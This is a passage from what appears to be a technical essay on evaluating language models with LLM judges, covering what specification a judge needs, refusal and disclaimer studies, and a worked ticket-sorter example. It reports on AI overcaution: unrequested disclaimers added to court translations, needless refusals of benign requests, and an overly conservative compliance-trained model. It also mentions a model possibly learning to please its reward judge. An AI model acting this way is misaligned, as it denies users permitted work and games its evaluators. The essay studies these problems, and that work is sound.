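
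There is some evidence that models add warnings where they don't belong. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) examined how models translate and summarise material from criminal cases. Three LLM judges recorded whether each model refused and, separately, whether it did the task but added a disclaimer about the sensitive content. In a court translation, such a disclaimer adds text that isn't in the original. The researchers also tried having the judges score quality, but dropped this measure because the judges agreed only roughly. Counting disclaimers directly avoids the problem in the ticket example, where adding a warning raises the judge's overall score.

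The harm score also depends on a judge, so the bias can affect it too. In Zhang's study, rewording the judge's prompt changed one model's harmful rate by 24.2 points, so both the helpfulness and harm axes of a safety plot can be wrong.

### How judges and users score refusals

The evidence on refusals is better than the evidence on format. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) studied 49,938 single-question comparisons from Chatbot Arena. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled responses distinguished ethical refusals, which cite harm or rules, from technical ones, which cite something the model can't do. Ethical refusals won only 8% of their comparisons, and 4% when the other model gave a normal answer.

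In a follow-up, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs with the MT-Bench prompt. The table gives the percentage of wins, ties and losses for each response type. A disclaimer here is a caution attached to an actual answer.

| Response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36 / 31 / 33 | 46 / 9 / 44 | 50 / 3 / 47 |
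| Ethical disclaimer | 38 / 28 / 34 | 46 / 8 / 46 | 49 / 2 / 49 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 / 41 / 51 | 31 / 19 / 50 | 27 / 15 / 58 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 39 / 46 | 27 / 14 / 59 | 24 / 9 / 66 |

Pasch concludes that LLM judges reward ethical refusals more than users do, and calls this a moderation bias. The win rates exaggerate the difference because users call many more ties. GPT-4o and users judged ethical refusals the loser about equally often, so nearly all the extra wins GPT-4o gave refusals correspond to ties among users. Both models may have refused in some of these cases, and users might call two refusals a tie while a judge picks the better-worded one.

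Counting each tie as half a win allows for this. By that measure, an ethical refusal scores 23 points below a normal answer with users, 17 below with Llama and 10 below with GPT-4o. The gap between judges and users is smaller but remains. GPT-4o penalizes technical refusals about as much as users do, and Llama penalizes them more, which suggests that the judges respond to the ethical reason and not to refusals in general. Pasch's regressions, which control for length and for whether the other model refused, show the same pattern.

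If a safeguard turned a tenth of a model's normal answers into ethical refusals, these averages imply that the model's score would fall by 2.3 points with users as evaluators and by 1.0 point with GPT-4o. A team that used GPT-4o would therefore see less than half the drop measured with users.

The results for disclaimers weaken one assumption in the ticket example. With length held constant, an ethical disclaimer lowered the chance of a win by 5 points with GPT-4o and 11 with Llama, so judges don't seem to reward caution for its own sake. A blind judge might still prefer a label with a warning to a bare label, but probably because the warning adds information.

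#### Why user votes don't settle the question

Pasch doesn't claim that the users were right. Neither the users nor the judges had an operator's policy to consult. GPT-4o's lenient score is closer to the truth than the users' votes if the policy required a refusal, and further from it if the policy required an answer. Pasch's first study found that users minded refusals less when the request was highly sensitive, so their votes partly reflect ordinary ideas of what a model should refuse, but they can't reflect a particular company's rules.

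User ratings may not depend on why someone made the request. For *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. How the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in people's views of what it should have done, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. Giving general information without actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. A model whose operator requires flat refusals would therefore get worse ratings than one whose operator allows partial answers, even if both follow their policies perfectly.

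Satisfaction can also be higher for the wrong behaviour. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people who encountered refusals were more satisfied with made-up answers than with the refusals. Adding an explanation to infrequent refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, so the wording of a refusal can change how much a safeguard lowers measured satisfaction without changing which requests it blocks.

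#### What users do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured the downside of refusals from users' behavior rather than ratings. His method uses the randomness in a model's output, which means the model can refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. He compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the content of the request and its estimated risk.

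The data came from logs of 15 models in public use. Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by about 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, a refusal had no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. Results also varied between groups of users of the same model.

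This method avoids relying on a helpfulness judge's preferences, although an LLM still identified the refusals. But whether users continue a conversation is an imperfect measure of helpfulness, because they may leave once they have what they need or stay to retry a request that the model refused. Kireyev attributes his one large positive estimate, which was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, to persistent users retrying refused requests. The method also doesn't distinguish refusals that an operator required from mistaken ones, so it estimates how users react to a refusal, not whether the refusal was a failure.

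### Tests that specify when to refuse

An LLM judge can identify a refusal much more reliably than it can decide whether the refusal was right. In the study of court material, three judges almost always agreed on which outputs were refusals. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that GPT-5.5 matched human labels for 95 of 100 responses when classifying them as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance.

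In tests of excessive refusal, researchers decide the correct behaviour in advance. *Safety Mid-Training* tells its refusal judge whether a request is harmful or benign, so the judge only has to determine whether the model answered. A response that opens with a disclaimer but provides the content counts as an answer. *HARC* (2026) uses two judges. The prompt for harmful requests states that the model should not comply, while the one for benign requests states that a refusal is over-cautious. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) shows its refusal judge only the request and the response, but uses it only on requests already labelled harmless.

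In each design, the label replaces the policy. If the label is right for the deployment, it satisfies the sufficiency condition for the narrow question of whether the model should have refused. Telling the judge that a request is benign removes the bias Pasch found, because the judge can't then give a model credit for a responsible-sounding refusal.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) built *OR-Bench* by having a language model rewrite harmful requests into 80,000 that sound dangerous but should be safe to answer. Three other models voted on whether each request was safe. The researchers estimate that only about 2% of the requests that passed were actually harmful. They rejected Claude 3 Opus as a voter because its judgments were too conservative, so different voters would have produced a different boundary between safe and harmful requests.

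They also ran all 32 models without system prompts, so the labels describe a general assistant with no operator. In one request, a shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods. A general assistant should answer, but the operator of a children's homework app might want the model to decline. If the same question reached the ticket sorter, the right output would be OTHER, which is neither an answer nor an explicit refusal.

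In OR-Bench, models that rejected more harmful requests also tended to reject more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is strong evidence of a trade-off under the benchmark's labels. But the correlation doesn't show how much any particular safeguard reduces helpfulness, because the models differ in many other ways. It also covers only refusals, so it misses other ways a safeguard can make a response less helpful, such as adding a warning that breaks a required format.

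### Judging utility and compliance separately

Some evaluators hide the system prompt from the helpfulness judge on purpose. Chen and colleagues do this in HIPO, a method for training models to follow an operator's instructions while remaining useful to the user. One judge scores how well a response complies with the system prompt, largely ignoring the user's request. The other scores how well the response satisfies the user and is told to ignore the system prompt. Chen and colleagues use two judges because a single judge tends to let one criterion influence the other.

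Leaving out a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, the training objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{user}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{sys}}] \ge \tau$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $r_{\text{user}}$ is the utility score, $r_{\text{sys}}$ is the compliance score and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable average compliance, here 0.7. Half of the test cases contain a conflict. In one, a pupil asks for the eight parts of speech, but the system prompt tells the model to act as a teacher who never gives answers and replies only with questions. In the other half, the request fits the system prompt. The table gives compliance and then utility for Llama 3.2 3B.

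| Training | Conflicting requests | Compatible requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.67 / 0.39 |
| Compliance only | 0.85 / 0.21 | 0.86 / 0.27 |
| Utility only | 0.50 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.79 |
| HIPO | 0.70 / 0.56 | 0.73 / 0.68 |

Chen and colleagues describe the model trained only for compliance as overly conservative. The conflicting requests can't establish this, because a teacher who follows the rules is bound to disappoint a pupil who wants the list. The compatible requests are better evidence, since the operator's rules didn't prevent the model from helping, and utility fell there too, from 0.39 to 0.27.

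#### When hiding the system prompt is sound

A utility judge without the system prompt is appropriate for measuring how fully a reply gives the user what they asked for. The score then isn't an estimate of $H$, and a low score for the teacher's reply isn't an error. An operator deciding whether to keep a rule can use this score together with the compliance score to see how much the rule limits what the user gets.

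Reporting the utility score alone as helpfulness is misleading, and so is treating any fall in it as a failure of the safeguard. The score is also meaningful only if the user is the person the output is for. In the ticket example, the customer never sees the output, so it makes no sense to ask how satisfying BILLING would be as a reply.

The utility judge may penalize a model for refusing correctly. It is instructed to give 0 to a refusal "without a valid reason", but the reason may be in the system prompt, which the judge must ignore. One system prompt in the HIPO data tells the model to protect its instructions by replying only "Sorry, bro! Not possible." A model that obeys gives no reason, so it could get 0 for utility and score lower than a model that disobeys by explaining its refusal.

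The compliance judge needs checking as well. When Chen and colleagues had other models rescore the outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, all four judges gave the version trained only for utility the highest utility score. But only DeepSeek-V3.2, which had supplied the training rewards for the version trained only to comply, gave that version the highest compliance score. GPT-4o rated it slightly less compliant than the version trained only for utility (0.57 against 0.59). The model may have learned to produce what DeepSeek scores highly as much as to follow a system prompt.

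An average threshold is also too weak to enforce a strict format. The compliance judge starts at 1 and typically subtracts 0.5 for a major violation. If it gave each correct label 1 and each friendly reply 0.5, the ticket sorter could write friendly replies to 60% of customers and still average 0.7. Training would push the sorter towards that 60%, because the utility judge scores friendly replies higher. Checking the format with a program first would avoid this.

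## Which parts of the specification a judge needs, and how to test it

Giving the judge the whole specification is the safest default, but system prompts and source documents can be very long, and some extra context makes a judge worse. So it helps to know what each part contributes.

### Switching four inputs on and off

Kumar and colleagues measured this on 166 answers from RAGTruth, 133 of which contained marked errors. They varied four factors:

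- whether the judge saw the user's question
- whether it saw the source passages
- whether it received typed requirements, which state what the answer must satisfy, sorted by kind
- whether the judging instrument was a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) or an "entailment graph", a program built on a small model that only checks whether one text follows from another

The researchers ran all 16 combinations of four factors with two settings each. They summarised the results with Shapley values, which divide a joint result among the inputs that produced it. Each input's share is the change from adding it, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added.

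All of the language model's gain in finding errors came from the source, which raised the share of marked errors it caught by 0.322. The typed requirements removed the most false positives, 3.59 per error-free answer. The question neither helped the model catch more errors nor reduced its false positives.

Kumar and colleagues had not planned this split. Their prediction covered all four factors and gave the instrument almost no role in finding errors, but the instrument's share was 0.181 and the source's only 0.105. Without a source, the entailment graph marks every claim as unsupported, so it catches every error but also raises 9.45 false positives per error-free answer. The researchers then recalculated the shares for the language model alone. This sensibly excludes a meaningless perfect score, but they did it after seeing the prediction fail, so the result is weaker evidence than a successful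 prediction would have been. The result also comes from a single run with only 33 error-free answers.

Averages can also hide how inputs interact. Stating the requirements raised the share of errors found by 0.015 when the source was present, but lowered it by 0.107 when the source was missing. For a team that always supplies the source, the relevant figure is the 0.015 increase rather than the average.

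The question probably didn't help because the marked errors were claims that the passages contradicted or didn't support, and a judge can check those without knowing what the user asked. On HaluEval, a judge without the source did worse when it saw the question. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645, compared with 0.790 when it saw only the answer.

A helpfulness judge needs to see the question, because an answer can match its source perfectly without addressing what was asked. But seeing the request can lead the judge to overlook a requirement stated elsewhere. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a case where the rubric required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English answer because it matched the language of the user's prompt.

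### Wrong, diluted and partial sources

Kumar and colleagues checked that the source helped because of its content by giving the judge passages from a different item, matched for task and length. The judge made 12.4 false positives per error-free answer with no source, 20.9 with the wrong source, and 7.5 with the right one.

The wrong source also raised the share of marked errors found, from 0.607 to 0.761. With so many more complaints, the judge hit some real errors by chance. An evaluator who counted only the errors found would have concluded that the wrong source was useful.

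Irrelevant documents did much less harm when the right source was also there. Adding 2, 5 or 10 of them lowered the share of errors the judge found from 0.923 to 0.903, 0.887 and 0.873, respectively. The researchers had expected ten documents to remove at least half the benefit of the source, but about 85% of it remained. This suggests that a system prompt with some irrelevant pages is a smaller risk than one from the wrong product.

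The judge didn't need the whole correct source either. The table compares five ways of supplying it for the same 166 answers. The judge also had the question and the typed requirements, which may be why it made fewer false positives than in the test with the wrong source.

| What the judge received | Share of marked errors found | False positives per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source | 0.927 | 3.36 |
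| The three sentences nearest each claim (11% of the source) | 0.908 | 3.73 |
| The source without those sentences | 0.870 | Nearly three times as many as with the whole source |
| Whole source, numbered, with a citation required for each fault | 0.922 | 2.88 |
| The entailment graph written out as text | 0.979 | 18.39 |

With only the nearest 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% of the errors it had found with the full source, but false positives rose slightly, so the result missed the researchers' target. Removing those sentences instead mainly caused the judge to report correct claims as unsupported, because the sentences supporting them were gone, though it still found 87% of the errors.

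Selecting passages may not work as well elsewhere. On HaluEval's summaries, showing the judge only selected evidence left balanced accuracy about the same (0.692 before, 0.680 after). Selecting by similarity is also a poor way to shorten an output specification. The rule "one of three words and nothing else" doesn't resemble any sentence in the friendly reply to the double charge, so a search for the nearest text would probably miss it.

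Requiring a citation removed about one in seven of the judge's false positives, with the judge still catching almost all the real errors it had caught before. Asking the judge to restate the source before judging lowered its accuracy on the HaluEval summaries from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

### Requirements that the task never stated

An evaluator who doesn't have the system prompt might ask a model to write plausible requirements. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, show that this can go badly wrong. Their main task was to write a security report identifying problems the researchers had planted in an invented cloud system. The researchers wrote six checks per system by hand, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote another twelve from an inventory of the system. A report had to satisfy every check to pass.

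The judge passed 95.8% of the correct reports with the handwritten checks but only 4.2% with the generated ones. It caught every flawed report with both sets. Changing the judge made little difference, since three Claude models passed 95.8–100% of correct reports with the handwritten checks and 0–4.2% with the generated ones.

Nearly all the generated checks that failed correct reports demanded something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Neither the security task nor the double-charge task asked for help fixing the problem, though it is natural to expect such help in both cases.

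Leaving out the checks altogether caused the opposite error. All three judges passed every correct report, but also 75–100% of those that had missed a planted problem. A blind judge can therefore be too lenient, and guessing at the missing requirements can make it far too strict.

The model couldn't correct its own guesses. In one test, it wrote 72 sample reports to check another generated rubric, and the judge's verdicts matched the ones the model intended on at least 71. The rubric still passed only 5.6% of the correct reports, because the model had written the samples to the same mistaken standard. Revising the rubric once with 36 labelled reports raised that share to 81–83%.

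The handwritten checks had an advantage because their author knew which problems were planted. But the pattern also appeared in RAGTruth, where people had labelled the answers. A judge with ten generic, model-written checks passed 41% of the faithful answers, compared with 81% without a checklist.

### From finding faults to scoring helpfulness

The four-factor experiment and the source controls measured how many marked errors a judge found and how often it flagged correct text. Extending these fault-detection results to helpfulness scores is a reasonable inference, since a judge that finds a fault in a compliant answer will probably score that answer lower, but it may also give the fault little weight.

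More accurate verdicts don't always make a judge more useful. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on judges' scores. When GPT-OSS-20B rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, its verdicts became less accurate in all four settings. Yet the models trained on its ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings produce fewer ties.

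The table combines these results with the evidence from earlier sections.

| Part | When the judge needs it | What goes wrong without it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | When it must decide whether the answer addresses what the user wanted | It can't recognise an answer that is off topic or incomplete | Weak. The request didn't help judges find unsupported claims, and the experiments didn't test its effect on helpfulness scores |
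| Output specification | Whenever the task restricts the form of the answer | It criticises compliant answers and misses violations | Strong that a blind judge's advice can break required formats, though from one dataset. Indirect for helpfulness scores |
| Source material | When the answer must agree with particular documents or facts | It rejects sound claims and misses contradictions | Strong for fault detection. The source helped on all eleven parts of LLM-AggreFact, but hardly at all on some long documents |
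| User's circumstances | When the right answer depends on who is asking | It scores for an average user and can miss risks to vulnerable people | Moderate. Several studies measured scores directly, but they relied mainly on LLM judges |
| Safety policy | When the deployment's rules differ from common practice | It applies the standard it learned in training | Moderate. Removing unusual rules does clear harm, but judges also ignore some rules they are given |

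The table has no rows for rubrics or reference answers, which matter here only when they carry one of the listed parts.

A request may not give an evaluator enough information about the user's circumstances, even when it includes several relevant facts. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each request. They tried the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention, and those that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the scores with and without the user's profile.

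### A withholding test

A team can find out which parts of the specification matter for its own tasks by keeping the outputs and the judge fixed and changing only which parts the judge sees.

1. Sample tasks from real use. Save each output together with everything the model was supposed to respect.
2. Score every output with the full specification, then repeat the run to see how much the scores vary by chance.
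3. Remove one part at a time and score the same outputs again, leaving the rest of the prompt identical. Also run a version with every part removed.
4. As a control, replace a part with the corresponding part from a different task, of about the same length.
5. Compare the scores with a program's results or with ratings from people who saw the full specification.
6. Check whether removing a part changes the score by the same amount for each system being compared.

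The repeat run matters because some judges are noisy. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) used a repeat run as the baseline when it reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels but kept their definitions. Agreement between repeat runs of the same judge ranged from 0.643 to 0.977, so an evaluator using a noisy judge could easily mistake random changes for an effect of the prompt.

Removing every part of the specification at once can reveal that some parts substitute for each other, as the rubric and the reference answer did for GPT-4o in Yamauchi and colleagues' study.

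#### A worked example

Suppose the software company wants to know whether a new version of its ticket sorter is better than the old one. It runs both on the same 20 messages. The old sorter outputs 16 correct labels and 4 friendly replies, and the new one outputs 18 correct labels and 2 wrong ones. A program gives 10 points to an output that contains only the correct label and 0 to anything else.

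The scores in this example are invented. With the full specification, the judge gives a correct label 9 points and a wrong label or a friendly reply 1. Without the customer's message, it can't tell which labels are correct, so it gives every label 8. Without the output specification, it gives correct labels 2, wrong labels 1 and friendly replies 9. In the control, it gets a support chatbot's output specification, which asks for a courteous reply, and it gives every label 1 and every reply 9.

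| What the judge sees | Old sorter | New sorter | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7.4 | 8.2 | +0.8 |
| Everything, repeat run | 7.3 | 8.2 | +0.9 |
| No safety policy | 7.4 | 8.2 | +0.8 |
| No customer message | 6.6 | 8.0 | +1.4 |
| No output specification | 3.4 | 1.9 | −1.5 |
| The chatbot's output specification | 2.6 | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| Program's score, for comparison | 8.0 | 9.0 | +1.0 |

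Removing the output specification lowers the old sorter's score by 4.0 points and the new sorter's by 6.3. The 2.3-point difference is enough to make the new sorter look worse than the old one, even though it is better. Removing the customer's message instead exaggerates the improvement, because the judge can no longer detect the new sorter's two wrong labels.

The control shows that the judge uses the content of the output specification. If the chatbot's specification had also produced scores near 7.4 and 8.2, the judge might be giving higher scores whenever its prompt contains any instructions.

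The judge may still need the safety policy, which this sample doesn't test. The friendly replies ask for card digits, which the policy may forbid, but they already score 1 for breaking the format. To test whether the judge needs the policy, the company needs a sample that includes outputs that follow the format but break the policy. Asgari and colleagues similarly note that a rubric check that catches nothing in a sample may still be needed for a rare flaw.

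Twenty messages are also too few for a real decision, because one more correct label would raise a sorter's program score by 0.5. A larger sample would reduce the uncertainty, which the company could estimate by repeatedly resampling the messages and recalculating the difference.

The comparison with the program should cover the size of the difference as well as its direction. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge compared raw and refined versions of code. It ranked them much as a human rater did, but the gap it reported was 2.8 times as large as the rater's. With one rater and 20 pairs, the study can't show which was closer to the truth, but checking only the ranking would have missed the disagreement.

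### When the judge's errors depend on the system

For tasks that a program can't check, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample and using it to correct the judge's scores. If the judge accepts a share $q_1$ of acceptable outputs and rejects a share $q_0$ of unacceptable ones, and it passes a share $\hat{p}$ of all outputs, the corrected share of acceptable outputs is

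$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Labelling is expensive, so a team might measure $q_0$ and $q_1$ on one system and reuse them for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why this can go wrong.

Suppose an old system produces acceptable outputs 70% of the time and a new system does so 80% of the time. The judge rejects 70% of unacceptable outputs from both. It accepts 90% of the old system's acceptable outputs but only 60% of the new system's, because the new system's are terse and the judge can't see that the task required terse outputs. It therefore accepts 72% of all the old system's outputs and 54% of the new system's.

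Correcting both results with the old system's error rates gives 70% for the old system, which is right, and 40% for the new one. This widens a false gap from 18 points to 30. Correcting the new system's result with its own error rates gives the right figure, 80%.

Fiedler found differences of this kind in real data. Two judges marked the answers that two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Fiedler scored each judge by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. In biology, one of the judges, Mistral Large, scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In maths, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Using a judge's error rates from one model's answers for both models could reverse the apparent winner and give a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

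A hidden requirement can easily create the same problem when one system follows it more often than another, although these experiments didn't test hidden requirements. The labelled sample should therefore include outputs from every system in the comparison. The labellers also need the full specification, or the correction will only move the judge's scores towards labels that were also made without it.

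### Costs and confidentiality

Longer prompts are often affordable. At the prices Kumar and colleagues list, adding 10,000 tokens to each of 1,000 judgements costs $3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $50 with Claude Opus 4.8. In their experiments, the cheaper judge with the source did better than the expensive one without it, so a team with a fixed budget should usually pay to include the missing material before paying for a more expensive judge.

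Checking each requirement in a separate call costs more because every call processes the prompt again. Ten requirements would raise those figures to $30 and $500 if every call included the full specification. Zhang and colleagues found that checking all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, although the effect was smaller for the stronger judge. A reasonable compromise is to use separate calls only for the requirements that the judge often gets wrong.

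For a specification with five parts, the withholding test takes only nine scoring runs: two with the full specification, five with one part removed, one with every part removed and one control. Testing every combination would take 32 runs. Human labelling is likely to take more work than either, since labelling 200 outputs at five minutes each takes about 17 hours.

Confidentiality can be a harder problem, because a system prompt may contain trade secrets or security rules that an operator doesn't want to send to an outside evaluator. The operator could run the judge on its own systems and share only the scores, keeping the judge's written explanations private because they may quote the prompt.

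Another option is to give the evaluator a shortened specification. Under the sufficiency condition, the judge needs only what could change its verdict, so the operator can remove names, prices and background that don't affect it. For the ticket sorter, the permitted labels, their definitions and the rule against any other text might be enough. If a model writes the shortened version, someone should compare it with the original, since models can add requirements that weren't there. The operator can also score a sample internally with both versions, as one more condition in the withholding test.

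The same approach works for private information about users. A judge scoring advice about fasting may need to know that the user has an ulcer, but it probably doesn't need their name or full chat history.

A judge that receives a system prompt might follow it by mistake. If the system prompt limits the output to BILLING, TECHNICAL or OTHER, the judge could return one of those words instead of a score. The judge's prompt should mark the specification as material for evaluating the output, and a program should check that every verdict is a valid score.
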